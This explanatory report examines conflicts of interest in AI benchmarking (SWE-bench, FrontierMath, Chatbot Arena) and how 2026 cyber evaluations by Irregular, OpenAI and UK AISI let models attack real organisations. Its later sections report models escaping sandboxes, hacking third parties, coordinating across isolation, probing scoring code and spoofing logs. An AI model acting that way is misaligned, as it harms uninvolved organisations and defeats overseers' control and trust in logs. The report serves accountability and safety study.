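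More recently, Gilbert and Soland also found a gap when they analysed pupils' answers to individual questions from 32 randomised trials. Programmes' measured effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on researchers' own exams than on other exams, a modest but meaningful difference in education. Gilbert and Soland suspected that a few questions on the researchers' exams closely matched the lessons and produced unusually large gains. Differences of this kind between questions explained about 15% of the gap, and the rest remains unexplained.

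*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used a US government archive of education research to compare studies by a programme's developer with independent ones. It counted a study as the developer's if the developer had conducted or paid for it. For the same programme, the developer's studies found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did, after allowing for differences in how researchers had carried out the studies.

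The Hechinger Report, which covered a 2019 draft, reported that the comparison used 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones. Only 18 programmes had both kinds, so the comparison within programmes draws on a small part of the archive. In that draft, the developers' figures for those programmes were about 80% higher than the independent ones.

These ratios don't apply directly to AI scores. A benchmark score above 50% can't double, and a bigger effect in a classroom is a different kind of result from a higher pass rate. A similar comparison for AI would need many models that both insiders and outsiders had tested on the same benchmark, and Reuel and colleagues found few of those in published results.

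### Bias or better work

When a test's designers and outsiders get different results, bias is only one possible explanation. In 2009, the criminologist Manuel Eisner described two explanations for why crime-prevention programmes tend to do better in trials that involve their own developers. In what he called the cynical view, developers bias the results because they have a stake in them, perhaps without meaning to. In the high-fidelity view, developers carry out the programme properly because they know it best, while outsiders make mistakes that weaken it.

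Singh and colleagues considered two explanations for why violence-risk tools performed better in studies by their designers. Designers may train assessors better and insist that they follow the manual, or they may decline to publish studies in which their tool performed badly. The available measures of study quality didn't explain the gap, but many studies didn't report them. Studies reported that assessors had been trained in the tool for only about a third of the groups, so the data can't rule out better training or closer adherence to the manual as a cause.

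For teaching programmes, there is more direct evidence of bias. Wolf and colleagues found some signs that developers withhold disappointing results. Independent researchers usually have to report to a government or foundation, whereas a company that paid for a study can choose not to publish it. The Hechinger Report also describes a reading study that did something similar to excluding failed tasks. It dropped struggling pupils from the programme group if they didn't finish, but kept such pupils in the comparison group.

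The gap between home-made and independent exams may have a different cause. Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin (2023) studied it across 373 studies, by EdCentral's count. They concluded that neither better execution of the programme nor the quality of the studies explained it. The two kinds of exam seemed to overlap only slightly in what they measured. A home-made exam can thus produce high scores without any dishonesty, because it covers exactly what the programme taught, yet be a poor guide to whether a school's pupils will read better in general. An AI company that builds a test around the tasks it trains on could produce the same effect.

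Eisner's high-fidelity view applies strongly to elicitation, because getting the best performance out of a model takes skill and knowledge of that model. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. If those games had tested for a dangerous skill with a threshold of 25%, the model would have scored below the threshold with the official harness and above it with OpenAI's. The outsider's error would have been the more dangerous one, because people might have released the model without safeguards it needed.

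In classrooms and forensic psychology, bias and skill both make the author's result look better. In a test for dangerous capabilities, they can have opposite effects. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a low score, but its engineers know best how to get a high one. If the company's score is well above an outsider's, better elicitation is a likely explanation, but if it is well below, the company may not have tried very hard.

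This rule isn't reliable, because companies sometimes want a high score on a dangerous skill. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn browser flaws into working attacks, in the same passage as its mathematics results. An independent benchmark designer's interests are harder to guess, because a low score shows that the benchmark is difficult and an alarming one attracts attention.

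Testing on new tasks can help separate skilful elicitation from tuning that works only on familiar ones. The hand-built harness in the Duke trial failed this check, with its score falling from 97.1% to 0%. The gain from the memory settings that OpenAI recommended seems to carry over much better. OpenAI first reported it on public games that anyone could study, but ARC Prize later found a large gain from similar features on unpublished games, with a newer model.

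Whether other people can verify a success also matters. On CyberGym, anyone with the old and patched versions of a program can confirm one, no matter who ran the test. A failure is harder to interpret because it might mean only that the team couldn't get the model to succeed with the settings it used. An outsider who reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore needs to show how hard the team tried, including which settings it used and whether the developer's engineers had a chance to suggest better ones.

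## What happens when the tested company helps build, fund or choose the test?

A company can influence its test results without running the test. It can write the tasks, pay someone else to write them, see them in advance, or decide which results the public sees. This can make a score less valid, if it no longer measures the ability it is supposed to measure, or less comparable, if the company had help that its rivals didn't. People may also distrust a correct score if they can't check it.

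| What the company does | What it mainly threatens | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes the test | Validity, because nobody else may look for its mistakes | SWE-bench Verified |
| Pays for the test | Trust, especially if the payment is secret | FrontierMath |
| Sees the tasks | Comparability, because it can tune its models to them | FrontierMath |
| Chooses which results appear | Comparability, and trust if outsiders can't count the attempts | Chatbot Arena, and a law school's software licence |

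### Writing the test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. Each task is based on a reported problem that was later fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

OpenAI thought that SWE-bench could underrate models. Some hidden tests rejected correct fixes, some reports were too vague, and some tests failed because of how the computer was set up. Software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. All the faults it had set out to remove had lowered models' scores. AI companies, including OpenAI, then made the new benchmark a standard part of their model announcements.

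In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. At least 59.4% of these tasks were faulty. The most common fault was a hidden test that required an unstated detail. For example, one test required a function named `get_annotation`, so it rejected correct fixes that used any other name.

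The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, not far above the record at the time. OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 usually passed, and some of those may also be faulty, with tests that accept a bad fix.

Models had also been trained on some of the answers, since the tasks and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled from the project's release notes a setting that the hidden tests required but the task never specified. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month rise in the record score, though OpenAI doesn't claim that memorization explains all 31 solutions. The company also used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks,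 including one from Anthropic and one from Google. All three reproduced details of some fixes or task descriptions, but nobody knows which company's scores gained most.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers in a separate review, with five on each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. This audit did look for tests that were too lenient. The engineers named that as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents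 for 4.1%.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing findings that discredited a test it had built and another it had recommended. But it took 18 months to publish the first audit, and it chose which tasks to check based on where its own model failed. It also recommended SWE-bench Pro about five months before publishing an audit of it. Outsiders could have audited the public tasks at any time, but the first audit alone took more than 800 individual reviews, which few of them could afford. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch gave it that rating in September 2026, over six months after OpenAI's announcement.

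SWE-bench Pro had an outside designer and still had the same faults. OpenAI largely blames the source material, because programmers wrote the hidden tests to check one particular change, not every valid way of making it. A different author using the same material would probably have made similar mistakes. Neither benchmark had anyone whose job was to check it before companies relied on the scores.

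### Paying for the test and seeing its tasks

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI was paying for the work, but Epoch didn't mention this. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Epoch kept the problems secret so that models couldn't learn the answers, and told contributors not to email each other about them.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and claimed a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its "support", but didn't explain who could see the problems. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many contributors hadn't known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu replied for Epoch that its contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's funding or access to the problems. He called this a mistake and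 said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the full terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to name OpenAI as a sponsor, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

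Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Several people on LessWrong wanted the promise in writing, but one of the contributing mathematicians doubted that this would help, since outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. During development, engineers try many versions of a model. If they can run each version on the benchmark, they can keep whatever raises the score, while a rival without access learns only its finished model's score. OpenAI denied having used FrontierMath to guide o3's development.

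The held-out set was meant to settle such doubts, but the economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would also own those problems and see their wording. Withholding the solutions prevents a model from memorising them, but a company that has the wording could hire mathematicians to solve the problems, or train its model on similar ones.

A held-out set can also reveal an unfair advantage. If OpenAI's models did much better on the problems whose solutions the company had than on the held-out ones, and rivals' models didn't, that would be strong evidence of one. But 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. For a model that solves 25% of problems, the standard error is about 6 points on the 50 held-out problems and just under 3 on the other 250, so the two scores would have to differ by about 13 points to rule out luck with reasonable confidence.

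No such evidence has emerged, and a result that looked like evidence had innocent explanations. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the released version of o3 scored lower in Epoch's April 2025 test than OpenAI had claimed in December. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, confirmed that the released one was a different model, tuned for chat.

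The damage to FrontierMath's credibility is much easier to establish. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said in January 2025 that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. In June, Epoch's director wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that OpenAI's exclusive access "has diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". If the 25% score was honest, OpenAI's own contract hurt the company by leaving it no convincing way to prove that.

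Secrecy also made errors harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version that Epoch released on 12 June fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Almost nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI could have found the errors in the 19 months since the announcement. SWE-bench Verified's tasks were public, so anyone could check them, but models could also learn the answers.

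After the correction, all scores rose and the rankings stayed similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems, so paying for the test didn't guarantee OpenAI the top place. But OpenAI's access may have given it an advantage. In November 2026, Epoch still stated on its page that OpenAI had exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

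### Choosing which results appear

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, gives companies much less control over the questions and the marking. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, the chance that a model with score A beats one with score B is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400)). A 100-point lead therefore means winning about 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead about 52%.

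Companies could, however, enter several unreleased versions of a model under made-up names, see the scores privately, and then decide which to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million votes on 243 models and collected their own sample of votes to identify private entries. They counted 27 from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

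How much this can raise a score is disputed. Singh, Nan and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures. In one passage the gain is about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another it is about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain depended on how much the simulated versions varied, and that the researchers had chosen this variation arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

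The researchers also entered two identical copies of a model without telling LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. But publishing only a company's highest score can still mislead readers, because the best of 27 equally good versions with those margins would score about 20 points too high on average.

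LMArena's better answer is that a lucky score doesn't last, because people keep voting after a model's release and the new votes pull its score back towards its true level. But a company that tests many versions can also find one that voters actually prefer. Two versions of a larger model in the same experiment scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. If some of that gap reflected a real preference, more votes wouldn't remove that part.

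According to The Decoder, LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps companies give people what they prefer. That is reasonable if the leaderboard is a guide to which released model people like best. It is less reasonable to conclude that the top company builds better models in general, because a rival that tested fewer versions might have had an equally good one without knowing it.

The ranked model also has to be the one people can use. In April 2025, Meta had instead entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please voters, and LMArena had to add the downloadable version separately. Willison (2025) reproduced LMArena's statement that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. More votes would not have corrected the mistake, because they were for a different model.

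Private entries also give a company data, since it receives the requests people send to its models. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they trained a model on a mix that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. It also complained that the researchers had put open models' share at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for downloadable models whose makers keep other parts private, a total of 38.6%.

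The critics also had a stake. Many worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after noticing that voters saw Cohere's model less often than rivals' models. They disclosed this. They said that only a few favoured companies knew about private testing, whereas LMArena said that everyone could use it and that the policy had been public since March 2024. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that all companies could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear.

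Singh, Nan and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena adopted neither proposal. Its September 2025 policy still let companies test several versions and withdraw them, but treated a score from before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in. In April 2026 the organisation, by then called Arena, began requiring companies that want a score published before the model is publicly available to confirm in writing that they will release the same model. Arena removes the score if it finds a difference. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy, still allowed several private versions in July 2026. These changes address lucky early scores and swapped models, but readers still can't tell how many versions a company tried.

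A company has even more control over published results if it can forbid its customers to test the product, because buyers then can't infer anything from an absence of bad reviews. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a start-up that offered a prominent law school a licence for its AI software on terms that banned any "test or review". The school nearly accepted, despite having experts in AI governance and its own AI committee, but last-minute negotiations removed the restriction. Ho and colleagues suggest that the school may have had more bargaining power than it realised, or that the clause was just standard wording. They name neither party, and a single case can't show how common such clauses are. A US federal agency would have had firmer grounds to refuse, because government rules require agencies to ensure that their contracts don't block tests of AI used in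 high-stakes settings.

### The case for company involvement

Companies have good arguments for taking part in tests of their own models. Epoch approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which contributed technical expertise as well as money. One LessWrong reader guessed that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, but assumed it had about 1,000 problems rather than the actual 300. If companies don't pay for such benchmarks, governments or charities have to, even though the companies profit from the models.

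Tested companies also have knowledge and access that outsiders lack. OpenAI organised about 5,000 individual reviews to build SWE-bench Verified. It later read GPT-5.2's private reasoning, which companies rarely show to outsiders, and found evidence that the model remembered answers.

These arguments support a sponsor contributing money, staff time and evidence, but not owning the questions, being the only company to see them, or deciding when the public learns who paid. A company might refuse to pay without some advantage in return, but in 2025 Epoch AI committed to keeping ownership of future benchmarks, naming the funders at release, and giving AI companies equal access. It still takes money from companies whose models it tests. For *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a later collection, it charges for access to the programs that check solutions and promises every buyer the same access.

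## Who answered for the AI security tests that reached real companies in 2026?

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. All four companies were working with the same outside tester, Irregular, an Israeli start-up that checks new models for security risks before release.

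The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop people from using their models for hacking, because the aim was to measure what the models could do. Such an exercise is safe only if the model can't reach real systems, but these models had internet access.

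On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from one of its tests and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The announcement prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own records two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500, the earliest from April. Each incident affected a different organisation, and neither of the two that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had noticed anything.

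In September the count rose to four incidents and seven runs. While gathering transcripts (the records of what a model did) for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. One, from January, showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into a real system. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the January case before that scan because it was preparing for METR's review, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* credits the scan with finding the incidents.

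### Who did which job

Statements from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Irregular show roughly how they divided the work. Meta isn't in the table. It confirmed in early August that Irregular was involved in its incident (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), but how the two companies split the work isn't public.

| Duty | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests | Google's tests |
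| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote the scenario | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular |
| Supplied the environment | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular |
| Told the model it had no internet access | Anthropic | Someone did, but who is not public | Not public |
| Ran the test | Anthropic and Irregular, exact split not public | Irregular | Irregular |
| Watched the logs | Both to some extent, Anthropic mostly by sampling afterwards | Not public | Not public |
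| Found the fault | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Irregular told Google in late July |
| Told the victims | Anthropic | Not public | Google, by its own account |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, an undated post that seems to be from August, explains how one scenario went wrong. Irregular's engineers invented a company name for the target, and the firm's usual check that such names don't belong to anyone missed a little-known website with that name. Models from several AI companies then attacked the real site, so adding up the companies' victim counts would probably count it more than once.

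The least certain entry is who ran Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says its partners create evaluations and help run them, but it calls the prompt its own, and it had the transcripts. In the January incident, the model tried eight times to abandon the exercise and couldn't, because of what Anthropic called a misconfiguration in "our evaluation harness", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Most likely, Anthropic ran the model and Irregular hosted the network the model was supposed to attack.

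If so, the prompt and the network belonged to different companies. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but Irregular controlled the equipment, and neither company checked the claim carefully enough before the tests began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody sets up the network wrongly, the instruction still applies, but the factual claim becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

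Another gap was that none of the prompts listed which systems were off limits. Irregular says the instructions for its scenario gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network.

Nobody seems to have had the job of watching the tests as they happened. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a person to step in. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and that its security work had missed "third-party evaluations above all". Irregular says monitoring is hard because the logs of hacking tests are full of attacks, so ordinary security tools flag nearly everything. It also runs thousands of simulations before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

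### A misunderstanding or a misconfiguration

Anthropic's July post attributes the open connection to both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. These explanations imply different faults. A misunderstanding would mean the companies failed to communicate, so one expected the model to have internet access and the other didn't. If both wanted a sealed network and somebody set it up wrongly, that suggests the fault lies with whoever maintained it.

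Irregular's account is just as ambiguous. The company says internet access was unintentional, but it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need the internet, and it promises to document each setup more clearly to prevent "future misunderstandings". In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular and the AI companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically had internet access. This supports the first explanation, but it comes from only one person.

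Anthropic promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", citing the engineering custom of reviewing accidents without assigning blame. It did not admit sole fault. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules. Under these rules, testers should verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor runs live. Anthropic says it follows the same rules itself. In the tests that went wrong, each company could assume that the other was checking the network and watching the logs, which are now written duties.

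Irregular's main defence is that its customers' incidents all came from one issue, which "originated from a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic says that its three July incidents each involved a different scenario, and the January incident involved another. That doesn't fit Irregular's claim of a single scenario, but the incidents may still have come from one network fault if several scenarios shared the same open connection. The January incident gives some support for this, because the model left through the same route as in one of the later incidents.

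The wording used to describe the events affects how serious they sound. The companies themselves counted nine incidents: four at Anthropic, three at Google, and one each at OpenAI and Meta. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, largely accepted Irregular's description and argued that a single misconfigured environment is a matter of managing suppliers rather than of what models can do.

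### Who told whom, and when

Anthropic made a public disclosure on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August, and Meta by 7 August. Google confirmed its three May incidents on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google hadn't thought it needed to disclose the incidents publicly because they caused the companies no harm.

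That delay makes Irregular's statements look evasive. On 7 August, Martin reported that the firm had declined to say whether any other clients were affected. Yet Irregular later said it had notified all the relevant companies in late July, and Google confirms that it heard then. So Irregular knew about a fourth client when it declined to answer. A duty of confidentiality to Google could explain the silence, but Irregular's own post also claims that it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". If that post is from August, the claim was wrong, because Google hadn't commented. (Elsewhere in the post, Irregular refers to only "some of the relevant parties".)

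The accounts also differ on who notified whom. Anthropic says it found the fault and told Irregular on 27 July. In September, an Irregular spokesperson said that "all relevant labs were notified in late July", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Constantin took this to mean that Irregular had told all four labs, including Anthropic, which contradicts Anthropic's account.

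Most likely, Anthropic told Irregular, and Irregular then told the others. This fits the date in OpenAI (2026), which says the company heard from Irregular on 29 July. It also fits Irregular's post, which describes containing the problem after working with one of its customers.

It is less clear who told the victims. Anthropic says it notified its three victims on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them on 30 July. Google says its security team contacted the companies its model had entered. OpenAI says the affected parties know but does not say who told them, and Irregular says only that it "ensured" they heard. The owner of the site that several models attacked may have received several notices or just one.

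### How much of the fault was in the models

If the only fault was an open connection, the companies that set up and ran the tests are responsible. If the models also behaved badly, whoever trained them shares the responsibility, and Irregular had no part in the training.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. By then it had tested those claims by restarting models partway through the recorded runs and changing the evidence they saw.

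Claude Mythos 5 had the worst results. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. This happened much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model had stopped on its own during the original incident but continued in most of the restarted runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

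Irregular says the incident in its post shows nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour, because the site was an easy target for most leading models. Anthropic's tests are evidence against this. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that the newer models may have guessed that the copy was a simulation, so the gap may be smaller in real conditions.

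Google told the Wall Street Journal that it didn't consider its incidents a fault in the model, because Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real service. Stopping in all three cases is stronger evidence than stopping in one, but the case of Anthropic's research model shows why a company should rerun such incidents before concluding that the model isn't at fault.

### Two failures without a vendor

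Irregular had no role in the Hugging Face attack, which happened during OpenAI's internal evaluation of its own models. The models' filters were off, and the test environment was supposed to let them do nothing except install software packages. They broke out through a flaw that nobody had known about.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR then spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and published its findings on 26 August. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises METR's findings that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 joined the attack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also published a review.

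OpenAI first reported that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded in its outside review that they were trying to find out how the scoring program worked. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so investigators can't always rely on logs.

UK AISI, rather than a vendor or the model developers, was in charge of its test, which began on 25 July. The institute gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. The prompt listed the simulated networks the models could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but didn't specify how the models could use the wider internet. UK AISI considers this omission a possible cause of what followed. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised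 actions.

| | Irregular's tests for Anthropic | OpenAI's own test | UK AISI's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who set it up and ran it | Irregular and Anthropic | OpenAI | UK AISI |
| Internet connection | Open by mistake | Restricted, but the models broke out | Open on purpose |
| Who noticed first | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | Hugging Face | UK AISI's security monitoring |
| Time until the tester knew | Around three months for the April incident and seven for January's | Over a week | Three days |

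UK AISI was the quickest by far, containing the activity within about an hour of detecting it, though OpenAI didn't hear about it until 3 August, six days later. But the three cases aren't a fair comparison. UK AISI's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and a quieter intrusion might have gone unnoticed for longer. The institute also started its test four days after OpenAI's announcement, when everyone in the field had reason to be alert.

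UK AISI may not have had all the available information. Anthropic knew by 24 July that Mythos 5 had compromised a real organisation during a test. On 25 July, UK AISI began a test in which the same model had open internet access. Anthropic's posts of 30 July and 31 August don't mention warning the institute. If Anthropic didn't warn it, the separation between developer and tester was a disadvantage here, because a single organisation would have found it easier to stop the second test.

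METR (2026) said on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This doesn't show that its way of dividing the work is safer, since METR may run fewer tests that require models to attack anything.

### What dividing the work changed

Failures occurred when a vendor and a developer shared the work, when a developer did everything, and when a government institute tested other people's models, so removing the vendor wouldn't have prevented them all. Sharing the work did create one weakness, because Anthropic's prompt described a network that Irregular had set up. A single team could make the same mistake, but it would only need to check its own equipment. OpenAI knew its network was restricted and still lost control, because the models found a flaw that it didn't know about.

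In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the blogger thezvi blamed OpenAI and Anthropic for the same basic error of leaving models unsupervised with lowered safeguards, without first having them try to break out. Anthropic's new rules cover both supervision and break-out attempts, and any tester could follow them, with or without a vendor.

Dividing the work both hurt and helped detection. A shared vendor spread one fault to four AI companies, and none of them noticed for months. But once Anthropic found it, the vendor could alert the others. OpenAI and Google learned about break-ins by their own models because Anthropic, a competitor, had searched its logs. If each company had built its own environment, the others would have learned less about their own systems from Anthropic's discovery.

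An outside tester can also challenge the developer's explanation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that after the UK AISI incident, Anthropic and the institute both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If one organisation had done all the testing, the public might have heard only one explanation.

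The clearest effect was on how easily outsiders could assign blame. Nobody disputes that OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test, or that UK AISI chose to allow internet access in its own test. In the Irregular case, outsiders still can't tell whether a misunderstanding or a technical error left the internet connection open, whether one scenario was faulty or several, or who should have been monitoring the test.

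### Who could demand an answer

Accountability in Bovens's sense requires somebody who can question the people responsible and impose consequences. Irregular's customers could do both because they could stop using its tests, and Anthropic did pause them. The AI companies faced much weaker questioning. OpenAI briefed its Safety and Security Committee, an internal body, and investigated the attack jointly with Hugging Face.

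METR can question a company only as far as the company allows. Its contract with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. The contract initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both agree. METR can embarrass a company by publishing its findings, but it can't fine the company or order it to change anything.

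On 5 November, METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation into the hacking incidents. No findings from that investigation appear to be public.

Courts could impose heavier consequences, but no prosecution, fine or ruling over the Irregular incidents seems to be public either. In August, Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer Martin's questions about whether victims were considering legal action or the police had been in touch. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, argued in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint, and must bring charges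 if an offence looks plausible. That isn't true everywhere, because prosecutors in countries such as the United States can choose whom to charge.

A victim would also need evidence, most of which belongs to the companies. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, but in July it said it couldn't yet release the other transcripts without exposing the organisations affected. Irregular wants the industry to agree in advance on a framework for sharing transcripts after an incident. Until there is one, an organisation that never noticed the break-in depends on the companies behind the test to learn what happened to it.

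## How do other safety-critical fields divide test design from testing?

In the AI security tests that reached real companies, nobody had clearly taken on the jobs of checking the network and watching the logs. Several older industries assign jobs like these in written rules. The five below divide the work in very different ways, and none gives every job to a separate organisation.

| Product | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who pays | Who judges the result | Who checks the tester |
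| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption modules | A standards committee, with changes by NIST | A laboratory the vendor picks | The vendor | NIST and a Canadian agency | NIST's accreditation programme |
| Industrial safety systems | The project team | The project team | The company | An assessor outside the team | Varies by industry and country |
| New drugs | The drug company | Doctors at hospitals and clinics | The drug company | A regulator | Company monitors, ethics committees and government inspectors |
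| Cars | Euro NCAP | An accredited laboratory | The carmaker, a Euro NCAP member or a third party | Euro NCAP | Euro NCAP |
| Face recognition software | NIST | NIST | The US government | NIST scores it, and buyers decide | No outside body routinely |

### Encryption modules

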